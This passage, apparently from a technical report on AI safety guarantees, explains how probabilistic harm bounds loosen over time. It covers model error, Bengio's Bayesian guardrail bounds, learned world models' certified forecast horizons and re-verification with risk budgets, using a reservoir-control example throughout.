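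Careless grouping can ruin the bound. Suppose the modeller calls two levels similar if they are within 10 cm of each other, and accepts a prediction if a chain of similar levels connects it to the real outcome. A long enough chain connects an empty lake to a full one, so the modeller could accept a prediction of one when the outcome is the other. Bian and Abate construct a system in which every step passes a test like this, however small e is, yet two steps later an event is certain from one state and impossible from a supposedly similar one.

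The limit e must also hold in every state that the controller can reach. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a bound with a separate term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that produced the data. If human operators always kept the lake low, the records contain little about how it behaves when nearly full. If the controller keeps it higher, the model's errors could be much larger than those the engineers measured.

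Finally, e must hold given that no error has happened yet. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) illustrates this with someone guessing the PIN of a padlock. In the model, the lock never opens, so the model is wrong only when a guess succeeds. With 10,000 possible PINs, the first guess succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000. Each failure rules out one PIN, so if the first 4,999 guesses fail, the next succeeds with probability 1 in 5,001.

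Setting e to 1 in 10,000 gives a 39% chance of opening the lock within 5,000 guesses, which is below the true chance of 50%. Setting it to 1 in 5,001, the highest value in the series, gives a valid bound of 63%. A gate that wears out resembles the padlock, because the longer it has worked without trouble, the closer it may be to failing.

If the engineers know only the overall chance of an error on each day, they can still add up the chances. The total, n × e, is a valid bound no matter how the errors depend on one another. For the padlock, the bound is exactly 50%.

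### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error, have studied the same problem since at least 2002, when Kearns and Singh published *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores. Their simulation lemma shows how accurate the model must be for any policy to earn nearly the same payoff in it as in the real environment. If the only payoff is one point when harm first happens, the expected total payoff is the probability of harm, so results of this kind also apply to harm bounds.

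In Kearns and Singh's version, it is enough if every probability in the model is accurate to within roughly

(ε / (N T G))².

Here ε is the acceptable error in the payoff, N is the number of states, T is the number of steps and G is the largest possible payoff. If G stays the same, doubling T requires probabilities four times as accurate. The number of visits to each state that guarantees this accuracy grows with the fourth power of T, so a period ten times as long takes 10,000 times as many visits. This much accuracy and this many visits are sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

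Later versions measure the model's error at each step by total variation. If that error is at most e, the probabilities after k steps may be off by k × e. Payoffs arrive at every step, so the error in the total payoff is the sum of these errors. It grows with the square of the horizon and is about n²e/2 over n steps. Harm that counts only once isn't summed over steps, so its probability is off by at most n × e.

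Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual proof overcounts the model's error. It adds more misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. They instead track the probability that the model and the real system share, as in the coupling above, and find that at least (1 − e)ᵗ of it remains after t steps.

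The correction matters most over long periods. Suppose e is 1 in 10,000 and the effective horizon is 10,000 steps. The usual lemma allows an error as large as the largest possible payoff, so it rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr's version halves that bound, and they prove that no general bound can be smaller. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from training models differently rather than from better error analysis.

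### How far a given accuracy reaches

Suppose the town's engineers prove that the modelled lake never overtops, and the model's error is at most 1 in 10,000 per day. These errors accumulate as daily risks do, so the bound on the real lake's probability of overtopping reaches the town's 1% tolerance in about 100 days and 31% in ten years.

While n × e is small, 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ is close to n × e. If d is the tolerated risk, the longest useful safety horizon is therefore about

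d / e steps.

| Model error per day | Time until the allowance reaches 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.8 years |
| 1 in a million | 28 years |

The safety horizon therefore grows in proportion to the model's accuracy, unlike the horizon of a chaotic forecast.

Even so, the model must be extremely accurate. To cover ten years, e must be below about 2.7 in a million per day, which is the daily risk the town tolerates from all causes. If floods and gate failures in the model already account for 0.6 percentage points of the 1%, e must be below 1.1 in a million.

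Statistics alone can hardly establish such a figure. If the daily chance of a storm is about 5%, estimating it to within 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) with 95% confidence would take about 18 million days of independent observations, or about 50,000 years. An error of that size is still far too large for a ten-year guarantee.

One way to avoid the accumulation is to predict the final outcome directly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares the two approaches for AI agents. If an agent simulates H steps and then evaluates the result, its error can grow in proportion to H, up to a maximum of 1, whereas the error formula for predicting the result's value directly does not include H. But for the reservoir, the engineers would have to know how accurate the direct prediction is, and a century of records contains only ten separate ten-year periods to check it against.

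A more practical way is to build a cautious model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to over-approximate the possible effects where feasible, so that it covers at least everything that could really happen. The model can then give a range for the chance of a storm, say 4% to 7%, and is wrong only if the true probability lies outside that range. This is much less likely than missing an exact figure, but the verifier has to work with ranges.

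### Ranges of probability

A range that looks narrow for one step can become very wide over many steps. Suppose the risk of harm per step is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

| Steps | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

Even the highest risk figure might be acceptable after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, and a harm bound has to use 63%.

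Real systems also move between safer and more dangerous states. In a Markov model, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. An interval Markov model gives a lower and an upper limit for each of these probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys such models and describes an efficient way to find the worst case.

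The verifier works backwards from the end of the period. Suppose it has already calculated the chance of harm from each of tomorrow's possible states.

| Tomorrow | Allowed probability | Chance of harm from there | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtopped | 0.01–0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| High | 5–20% | 2% | 20% |
| Normal | 70–95% | 0.1% | 79.9% |

The verifier first gives each state its minimum probability, and these minimums add up to 75.01%. It then adds the remaining 24.99% to the most dangerous states first, filling each to its maximum before moving on. In the worst case, the chance of harm is 0.1% + 20% × 2% + 79.9% × 0.1%, or about 0.58%. Filling the safest states first gives the best case, about 0.2%. The verifier repeats this calculation for every state and every earlier day.

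### Fresh worst cases and fixed unknowns

This calculation uses the worst probabilities for each state and day separately. That is appropriate for modelling the upstream operator, who can behave differently each day. It may be too pessimistic for an unknown that never changes, such as how much rain the valley's soil absorbs.

Whether the risk is fixed or can change at every step often makes no difference. In the example with 10,000 steps, the worst risk is 1 in 10,000 per step in both cases. Suilen and colleagues report a general result by Iyengar from 2005 that both assumptions give the same answer if the policy depends only on the present state and the probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for any other.

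A verifier can overestimate risk when one unknown affects several states and it assumes the worst case separately for each. Suppose the soil either absorbs little rain, which makes winter storms dangerous, or absorbs a lot and releases it in spring, which makes the spring melt dangerous. Over ten years, the dangerous season contributes a 0.8% risk and the other season 0.1%. The true risk is about 0.9% in either case, so the controller meets the town's 1% limit. A verifier that picks the worst soil separately for each season counts 0.8% twice, gets 1.6%, and rejects the controller.

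They can also differ when the controller learns. It might learn in its first winter that the soil absorbs little, and leave more room in the lake from then on. If the soil could change every day, that knowledge would be useless. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's remark that a policy that depends only on the present state is not the best one when the unknown is fixed.

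A worst case chosen anew each day is always at least as bad as a fixed one, so the bound remains valid. Verifiers accept the extra pessimism because finding the best policy against a fixed unknown is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A second paper called *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the day-by-day calculation works for all choices of payoff only if the unknowns in different states are independent. But when there are only a few fixed possibilities and the controller is given, the verifier can check each possibility in turn, as with the town's three rainfall models.

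### Errors of structure

So far, each step has brought a new chance of error, but a structural error is present from the first day. The model may leave out a cause altogether, such as a hillside that could slide into the lake. Japan's earthquake mapmakers made this kind of error in mapping the hazard off Tohoku.

Suppose there is a probability s that the model's structure is wrong, and that nothing is known about the risk in that case. The bound must then allow for certain harm if the structure is wrong, and for step-by-step errors if it is right:

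s + (1 − s)(1 − (1 − e)ⁿ).

This never falls below s, however short the period. The table uses a 0.5% chance of a structural error and a step-by-step error of 1 in a million per day, and assumes no risk inside the model.

| Period | Tolerated risk | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.00027% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.54% |
| 10 years | 1% | 0.86% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 4.1% |

The model can support a ten-year guarantee but not a one-day guarantee at the same rate of risk. The proof offers no protection if the model's structure is wrong, so the bound can't fall below the probability of that error. This floor makes the one-day bound nearly 2,000 times too high, and splitting ten years into daily windows would not remove it.

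Engineers can lower the floor with evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed structure. If the lake is almost empty, and even the largest conceivable landslide and storm together could not fill it in a day, the one-day risk is negligible whichever model is right. Such arguments are harder to make for longer periods. Over ten years the lake will often be nearly full, so the town has to rely on its judgement of s.

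### Learning which theory is right

The town could list many possible structures instead of guessing s, and use the data to decide between them. Bengio and colleagues prove harm bounds for this approach. All of these bounds require the true structure to be on the list with a prior weight (starting plausibility) above zero.

The simplest result is for independent observations from a distribution that never changes. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most plausible one. The verifier then multiplies each theory's plausibility by the harm it predicts and picks the theory with the largest product. That theory is no more plausible than the true one, so to have the largest product it must predict at least as much harm. Its prediction is therefore a valid upper bound. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, so it can't be used to tell when the bound becomes reliable.

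River data are not independent, since a high river today makes a high river tomorrow more likely. With dependent data, the true theory might never become the most plausible. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its plausibility never drops below δ times its prior weight.

The paper explains this using a share whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's plausibility. If the true theory is generating the data, the price does not rise on average. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the chance were higher, an investor could make a profit on average by buying at the start and selling when the price reached that level.

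To get the stronger bound, the verifier ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in this group at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the group, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the group predicts is an upper bound on the true probability.

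For the town, δ acts like the floor s, because it is the chance that the true theory ever drops out. Suppose the town sets δ to 0.1% and the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000. Then α must be below 1 in a million, so the bound must account for theories whose plausibility is only one in a million. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes the results as assuming a "sufficiently broad prior". But a broader prior can loosen the bound. If a million theories share the prior equally, α must be below 1 in a billion, and a single far-fetched theory could push the bound up to 1.

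The bound on the town's total risk includes δ only once, however long the controller runs, but the risk of each action accumulates. If the controller takes one action a day and the verifier blocks any action whose bound exceeds C, the total risk over n days is at most δ + nC. Keeping that total within 1% over ten years, with δ at 0.1%, requires a C of at most about 2.5 in a million.

Choosing a larger α makes the controller less cautious but can remove the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues' toy game had 1,024 equally weighted theories, so the theorem gives no assurance unless α is below about 1 in 1,000. At larger values the bound still held more often than the theorem promised, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually led to an estimate that was too low.

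### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list of only two theories, that heads comes up 60% of the time and that it comes up 40% of the time. The evidence swings back and forth between them forever, so each theory repeatedly becomes almost certain. If heads means harm, then whenever the 40% theory is far enough ahead, the verifier drops the other one and reports a bound of 40%, which is below the true probability of 50%.

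More computing power doesn't solve the problem of an imperfect world model. Bengio hopes it will let AI systems calculate the plausibilities of hypotheses more accurately, but the harm bound can still be false if the list of hypotheses is wrong.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on these results, accepts that the theorem is correct and not trivial, but objects that the requirement for a true theory on the list cannot be checked independently. Checking it would require showing that the AI's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is much the same problem the bound was meant to solve. The note also argues that if the requirement fails, the guarantee disappears rather than weakening gradually.

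The second point is too strong. Even if no theory on the list is true, the guarantee weakens gradually as long as one theory is within e of the truth at each step. By the coupling argument, n real observations match observations drawn from that theory with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. The theory therefore stays in the verifier's group for those n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ − δ, and its prediction of harm at any step is off by at most e.

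The bound loosens quickly, though, because n includes all the data the verifier learned from. With 100 years of daily records and ten years of operation, an e of 1 in 10,000 gives a 98% chance of at least one mismatch, so the guarantee is worthless. An e of 1 in 10 million reduces that chance to 0.4%. Someone would have to show that the list contains a theory that accurate, so the note's first objection still applies.

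Bengio and colleagues list this question among their open problems. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like people's cautious stories of what could go wrong. For the reservoir, such a theory might describe how a landslide could fill the lake without having to predict each day's weather correctly.

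## Can a learned world model say how far ahead it can be trusted?

Engineers can train a neural network on recordings of a system to predict how the system responds to actions, instead of writing a world model by hand. Many robots now plan with such models. A bound on harm needs a limit on the model's error per step, but engineers have no obvious way to get that limit for a learned model because nobody chose the rules inside the network. Researchers have tried to work out how far ahead the model can be trusted from the network itself or from its record of past predictions.

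### Running a model on its own predictions

A typical learned world model compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers, the latent state. It also learns a function F that takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. To look further ahead, the model feeds its own predictions back in. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) writes this as

ẑₜ₊ₖ = F(ẑₜ₊ₖ₋₁, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁).

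Here ẑ is a predicted latent state, a is an action, and the run, or rollout, starts from a real observation at time t.

F can magnify any error in its input. Single-step training also uses only real states, whereas a rollout soon gives F slightly wrong states that were not in its training data, and its predictions from those may be poor. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the remedies, such as returning regularly to real observations, and concludes that none eliminates the problem. One remedy in the survey *World Models* (2026) is to keep rollouts short and start each from real data.

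A model's early accuracy is a poor guide to how long its predictions will stay accurate. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100 recorded robot actions through three models. The models' images looked about equally good at first, but by step 100 one model's images were severely corrupted in all three test recordings. In *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026), two versions of a robot model were almost equally accurate over the first few frames, but by frame 64 one had a third less image error than the other on a simulated dataset.

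Some parts of a forecast also stay accurate longer than others. When *Nano World Models* (2026) generated 50 frames of a shooting game, the scene's layout and the camera's movement held up while the weapon and the textures drifted. *WorldCycle* (2026) measures drift without a recording of the correct frames. It moves the camera along a path that returns to its starting point, where the view should match the first frame, and lengthens the path from 125 to 381 frames.

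An operator can't infer from a model's low average error how long one particular rollout will stay accurate, because the model may handle that situation badly. A planner makes this worse because it searches for actions with good predicted results, including actions whose results the model gets wrong. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, trained a model that located a block on a table to within a centimetre. A planner using this model to push the block never succeeded in a diagnostic test, however far ahead it planned. Wang's explanation is that the planner exploited situations the model predicts badly.

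### What symmetry can guarantee

Wang wants a model to come with a certificate that lists in advance which situations the model can handle and for how long. Wang starts from symmetry. If someone turns a table 90 degrees, along with the robot and block on it, the result of each push should turn 90 degrees too. An equivariant model has this rule built in, so turning its input turns its prediction by the same amount.

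Wang proves that if the model and the real system share a symmetry exactly, the model's error is the same in a scene transformed by that symmetry as in the original, however long the rollout. Checking a few basic symmetries covers all their combinations. In a toy system with six switches, six checks covered all 64 settings. The proof does not bound the size of the error, which may be large in the original scene and all its transformed copies.

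Real symmetries are often only approximate, for example because a robot's base is bolted to the floor. The errors in the two scenes then differ, and Wang's main theorem limits how fast the difference can grow. Suppose the model adds a mismatch of at most ζ at each step. In a direction with Lyapunov exponent λ, the accumulated mismatch after T steps is at most proportional to

ζ (1 + e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^((T−1)λ)).

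In an expanding direction (λ > 0), the sum grows exponentially, so the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the model's accuracy. In a neutral direction (λ = 0), the sum is T. In a contracting direction (λ < 0), the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − e^λ). The table shows how long the mismatch stays within 0.1 when the constant of proportionality is 1.

| Mismatch added per step | Expanding (×1.1 per step) | Neutral (×1) | Contracting (×0.9) |
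|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25 steps | 100 steps | Always (stays below 0.01) |
| 0.0001 | 48 steps | 1,000 steps | Always (stays below 0.001) |
| 0.00001 | 72 steps | 10,000 steps | Always (stays below 0.0001) |

The storm, the clock and the draining reservoir each showed a different kind of growth. A single world model can contain all three, so some parts of its forecast stay reliable for longer than others. In one of Wang's tests, a learned model predicted the chaotic part of a designed system for 3 to 10 steps, depending on the tolerance, and the contracting part for all 90 steps of the rollout. Wang also proves that the logarithmic limit is real, because for any approximate symmetry with an expanding direction, there is a system in which the mismatch grows exponentially from the start.

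A model can predict conserved quantities further ahead than it can predict a chaotic system's position. A double pendulum without friction swings chaotically, but its energy stays constant. If a model changes the energy by at most η per step, its energy is wrong by at most Tη after T steps. With an η of one millionth of the total, the error is at most 1% after 10,000 steps, although the pendulum's position became unpredictable long before. This could support a harm bound when harm requires a certain amount of energy. For example, a pendulum without enough energy to reach a barrier cannot hit it.

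### Reading a horizon from the model itself

Another of Wang's theorems calculates a horizon from the learned model alone. It uses the model's Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. Suppose that, under some suitable measure of distance, no small difference between two states grows by more than a factor Λ in one step. Then a starting error ε stays below a tolerance r for at least

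(ln(r/ε) − ½ ln κ) / ln Λ

steps, rounded down. The number κ allows for how unevenly the chosen measure treats different states and directions, and it is 1 if the measure is ordinary distance. For a starting error of 0.001, a tolerance of 0.1 and a Λ of 1.2, the horizon is 25 steps if κ is 1 and 21 steps if κ is 4.

The theorem covers small differences that grow inside the model but not the errors the model adds at each step, so a bad model could still receive a long horizon.

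The calculated horizon is close to the true one only for uniformly hyperbolic systems, where stretching and shrinking directions stay clearly separate everywhere. On a textbook system of this kind, the certified growth rate for learned networks was 17 to 26% above the true rate. On the Hénon map, where the directions get mixed up, it was about three times the true rate. Wang's method detects this mixing and abstains from certifying a horizon. It also abstained on Lorenz's three equations and on a 40-variable system. When it abstains, it gives a statistical estimate instead, an ordinary forecast horizon calculated from the model's estimated Lyapunov exponent. Wang found that such estimates could be too long.

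### When should an operator look again?

The 40-variable system, Lorenz-96, arranges its variables in a ring where every position follows the same rule. Wang trained an equivariant network with that symmetry built in and a dense network that could treat each position differently. Both predicted a single step very accurately, and their forecasts stayed useful for about as long. But the dense network's largest Lyapunov exponent was typically about 3.4 times too high, so the horizon calculated from it was far too short.

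A network can predict well and still get the growth of errors wrong. Suppose that a quantity x stays constant and a model predicts x + 0.001 sin(5,000x) for the next step. Each prediction is within 0.001 of the truth, but the model can multiply a tiny gap between two starting values by six in one step.

Wang then used both horizons to decide when to observe the system again. Both schedules used the same equivariant network for forecasts and had the same limited number of observations. Forecasts exceeded the permitted error on a median of 10% of steps with the accurate horizon, compared with 63% with the horizon based on the inflated exponent. The accurate horizon had a lower rate in all 20 repetitions.

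It may seem odd that too much caution led to more violations. The cautious schedule used up its observations early and then had to forecast the rest of the run without any. If H is the true horizon, L the length of the run, B the number of observations allowed and c the factor by which the exponent is too high, Wang's formula for the share of steps in violation is

(L − BH/c − H) / L,

or zero if that is negative. In a run of 1,000 steps with a horizon of 60 and 15 observations, an accurate exponent gives 4% and one that is 3.4 times too high gives 68%.

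If observations were unlimited, the inflated exponent would only waste them, but an exponent that is too low is dangerous for a harm bound because it makes the operator wait too long between observations. There are also ways to get the timing right without symmetry. Measuring the dense network's real horizon on extra data removed most of the gap. Two standard uncertainty estimates were about as accurate as the equivariant network's horizon, but one needed four trained models and the other needed test rollouts.

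### An audit of public models

Few public world models have built-in symmetries, so Wang also tested the method on models without them. Wang calculated a horizon for each of 84 models from TD-MPC2, a family of learned models that control simulated robots, and compared it with how long the model's predictions stayed within 20% of the truth.

In the first 15 models, the calculated horizon seemed right wherever small differences grew quickly, but this did not hold across all 84. The method gave no horizon for 42 models because their small differences did not clearly grow. Predictions still went wrong in 29 of those 42 because of the models' own errors. For the other 42, the real horizon was typically at most half the calculated one, and only 11 calculated horizons were roughly right.

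The logarithmic formula explains many of these failures, since it gives a horizon of zero whenever the initial error exceeds the tolerance, regardless of how fast errors grow. In 25 of the 42 models, predictions typically failed within three steps, before error growth had much effect. Among the 15 models whose predictions lasted at least five steps, the median ratio of real to calculated horizon was 0.94, though Wang chose this grouping after seeing the results.

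V-JEPA 2-AC, a much larger robot model from Meta, failed in the same way. Its calculated horizon was about nine steps, but on 40 recordings of real robots the error exceeded the tolerance at the first step. The tolerance came from the simulated robots and suited this model poorly, as Wang acknowledges. Even so, anyone relying on the calculation alone would have trusted the model for far too long.

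Wang compared TD-MPC2 models with 1 million to 317 million parameters and found that their calculated horizons did not improve steadily with size, although there was only one model of each size for each set of training tasks.

A calculated horizon can also become wrong when conditions change. For three models of a walking robot, the calculated horizon matched the measured one almost perfectly. In a later monitoring test, the models' predictions stayed accurate for only 37 to 63% as long as calculated, because the robot sometimes fell over.

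Wang describes the work as a small-scale proof of principle. The exact guarantees hold only where the real system has the symmetry, and the work demonstrated a reduction in sensing but not an improvement in safety. A test of whether well-timed observations would keep a system out of an unsafe region was inconclusive, because a weak controller caused the failures no matter how often it observed the system.

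### Predicting safety from camera images

An operator may be able to tell whether a car will leave the track without an accurate picture of the future. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predicted the probability of safety from recent camera images of a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical Donkey Car. Some of their predictors computed this probability straight from the images, while others first forecast future latent states or images and then assessed whether these were safe.

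Neural networks are often overconfident, so Mao and colleagues adjusted the probabilities using runs the networks had not trained on. The table shows, in percentage points, the typical gap between predicted and actual frequencies for a predictor without a forecasting stage.

| System | Steps ahead | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60, 120, 180 | 7.2, 13.5, 13.9 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
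| Cart and pole | 10, 20, 30 | 13.5, 40.3, 73.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Donkey Car | 30, 60, 90 | 6.6, 18.1, 28.0 | 2.9, 6.1, 7.5 |

The adjusted probabilities for the racing car stayed reliable up to 180 steps ahead but became less informative. When the same type of network had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", it called 27% of the unsafe futures safe at 60 steps and 54% at 180. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated, so good calibration at a long lead time doesn't show that a model can tell dangerous situations from safe ones. A predictor with a forecasting stage did better on the racing car, but the share of dangers it missed still doubled, from 18% to 36%.

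Mao and colleagues sorted predictions into bins of similar values and repeatedly drew random groups from each bin to put a guaranteed margin around the probabilities. For each group, they measured the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of safe outcomes. With 99 groups and a target of 95%, the margin is the 95th smallest gap. Under the method's assumptions, the gap for a new group drawn in the same way will fall within this margin at least 95% of the time. In tests, the gap fell within the margin for 96 to 99% of groups.

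The guarantee applies to group averages, not to a particular run, and only while new runs resemble the old ones. The margins averaged 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the system. Margins of that size may be good enough for deciding when a small car should slow down, but they are too wide to establish the reservoir's limit of 2.7 in a million per day.

Mao and colleagues' formal definition also considers only whether the car is on the track at one future moment. A car that leaves the track and returns by then therefore counts as safe, which it would not under a harm bound.

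The forecasting stage also produced blurred images, which caused errors in the network that classified scenes as safe or unsafe. On 500 badly distorted images from the racing car, the network misclassified 53% of the unsafe scenes as safe. Adapting the network to each image as it arrived reduced this to 7%, without new human labels.

### World models written as programs

If people can state a system's rules, a world model can be an ordinary computer program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a language model writes such a program from rules in plain language. The framework accepts the program if it runs correctly and never breaks declared conditions, such as a stock level never falling below zero. A second language model can also check the program against the rules.

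On three small test worlds, the accepted programs reproduced all 24 rollouts of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted each step itself reproduced none of them and made its first mistake after 2.3 steps on average. Schwoebel and colleagues explain the difference with (1 − e)ᵗ, the same formula that describes how a harm bound loosens. Here t is the number of steps and e is the error rate per step, which is zero for a correct program.

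The remaining errors lie in the specification and in perception, the step that turns observations into the program's variables. A reservoir program might calculate tomorrow's volume as today's volume plus inflow minus releases. If its author forgot that 20,000 cubic metres evaporate each day, the program would run exactly as written and overestimate the volume by 600,000 cubic metres after 30 days. If the gauge reads 20 cm too high, the program starts with too large a volume. In a chaotic system, even a perfect program would magnify a starting error.

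The automatic checks don't prove that the rules are right. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weak language model, every program it wrote passed the checks, but none handled all the cases correctly. The approach also works only for systems that people can describe with named quantities and clear rules. It could suit calculations about a reservoir, but not raw images from a camera at the dam.

### From a model's horizon to a working system

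*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about the plans made with it, the resulting behaviour, and safety over a long deployment. Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a robot's model may lose track of an obstacle hidden from its camera. The planner then chooses a path that looks clear, and a delay in the controls leaves too little time to stop. The survey covers 163 works but finds that few studies trace the whole chain from a prediction to its consequences.

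Most of the evidence on how far ahead a learned world model can be trusted concerns predictions. Mao and colleagues forecast whether cars would leave the track, but did not test whether acting on the warnings would prevent it. The TD-MPC2 audit measured how long predictions stayed reliable, not how often robots came to harm.

A working system must also detect when the assumptions behind its horizon no longer hold. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers approved for certain levels of visibility. A model may learn that collisions are more common in fog, but the car must also detect that visibility has fallen below the approved level and determine what it can still do safely.

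*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents keep updating an estimate of their model's error in each part of the environment and use it to decide how far ahead to plan. Delgrange writes that existing estimates are cautious and often assume that the data never change. Suppose a delivery robot has learned a warehouse's main corridor and finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts a clear route because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. With local error estimates, the robot could plan far ahead in the corridor, but a verifier would not certify the shortcut until the robot had more data.

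## Do many short guarantees add up to a long one?

The town could ask for a proof that covers the next few days, renewed every morning, instead of one that covers the next ten years. This is called receding-horizon re-verification, and it means proving safety for a short window, acting for part of it, observing the world, and then proving safety for a new window. But the town still wants protection for ten years, so it has to know how much protection thousands of short guarantees give together.

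### The re-verification loop

For the reservoir, one round of the loop could go like this:

1. The operators measure the lake and update the inflow forecast.
2. The controller plans the gate settings for the next ten days.
3. The verifier calculates an upper bound on the probability that the lake overtops in those ten days.
4. If the bound is within the allowance for one window, the controller carries out the first day of the plan. If not, the backup policy takes over.
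5. The next morning, everyone starts again from step 1, with a window that ends one day later.

Apart from the proof, this is model predictive control, which engineers developed in the 1970s for oil refineries and chemical plants. The algorithm in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2018) has the usual three steps: measure the state, find the best plan over a fixed number of future steps, and apply only its first action. It plans beyond the first action so that the choice of that action takes later effects into account.

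In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) give an example of a proof for one window. They checked neural networks that balance a pole on a cart or control a pendulum, in a model where commands sometimes fail. Their method divides the possible starting states into boxes. For each box, it calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure within a set number of steps. The town could prepare a similar table of bounds for different lake levels and inflow forecasts, and the morning check would then take only a few readings.

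### Adding up the windows

Suppose each window lasts one day and the windows follow one another without overlapping. If the dam has held so far, the risk in each new window is at most 1 in 10,000. The risk accumulates as before, to at most 3.6% in a year and 31% in ten years. Checks between windows do not change these totals, because passing a check does not remove the risk in the next window.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give a general rule for how safe each window has to be. For a mission of N steps to be safe with probability S, it is enough that each step is safe with probability

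(N − 1)/N + S/N.

With 3,650 steps and an S of 99%, that is 99.99973% per step, which matches the town's limit of 2.7 in a million per day. Wang and Gros point out that the rule can be needlessly strict because it doesn't account for violations tending to cluster. If a typical flood keeps the water above the crest for five days, adding the daily probabilities of high water counts the same flood five times. The town can avoid this by counting only the first day of each overtopping.

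The same steady growth appears in Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a driving AI whose traffic conditions change from one episode to the next. The system forecasts the conditions and, from them, how much clearance the car will have. Let n be the number of steps in a window, α the probability that the true conditions fall outside the forecast range, and q the probability at each step that the clearance is smaller than its predicted lower limit. The probability of at least one violation within T steps is then at most

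⌈T/n⌉ (α + nq),

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of windows. If n is 10, α is 0.1% and q is 0.01%, each window contributes 0.2%. The bound reaches 20% after 1,000 steps and 100% after 5,000.

In this formula, very short windows make the bound worse. Ten windows of one step each would contribute 1.1% instead of 0.2%, because α counts once per window. The bound is also far from the collision rate in simulation, where Tomashevskiy's method cut the rate from 17.5% to 0.2% in merging traffic with frequently changing conditions.

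### The trap in overlapping windows

Tomashevskiy's bound assumes that each window begins where the last one ended. But the algorithm carries out only the first action of each plan before making a new one, so its windows overlap.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, use a racetrack to show how a series of plans can each obey a risk limit and together exceed it. A car has to take two sharp bends as fast as possible, with at most a 10% chance of crashing. Taking either bend fast carries a 10% risk, and taking it slowly carries none. The first plan is to take the first bend fast and the second slowly, which uses up the whole 10%. If the car gets through the first bend, the planner makes a new plan with a new allowance of 10%, and takes the second bend fast as well. The total chance of a crash is therefore 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%.

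The reservoir's ten-day plans have the same weakness. Suppose each plan is allowed a risk of 0.1%. Ten plans carried out back to back cover 100 days with a total risk of at most 1%. But if the controller replaces its plan every day, only the first day of each plan is carried out, and all of the plan's 0.1% may fall on that day. The total risk over 100 days can then reach about 10%. In general, replanning at every step can multiply the cumulative bound by the number of steps in each plan.

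Huang and colleagues' remedy is a running risk budget, from which their planner subtracts the risk of each action it takes. The planner must always keep enough of the budget for an emergency stop, and the designers can also top it up by a fixed amount per step. In simulations of a junction with a risk limit of 1%, this planner collided in 1.0% of 1,000 trials, so it used its whole budget. A planner that renewed its budget every second collided in only 0.1%. Its risk didn't build up past the limit because each trial had just one risky moment and its forecasts were pessimistic. Exceeding the limit tenfold is the worst case, and ordinary driving may come nowhere near it, but a proof has to cover it.

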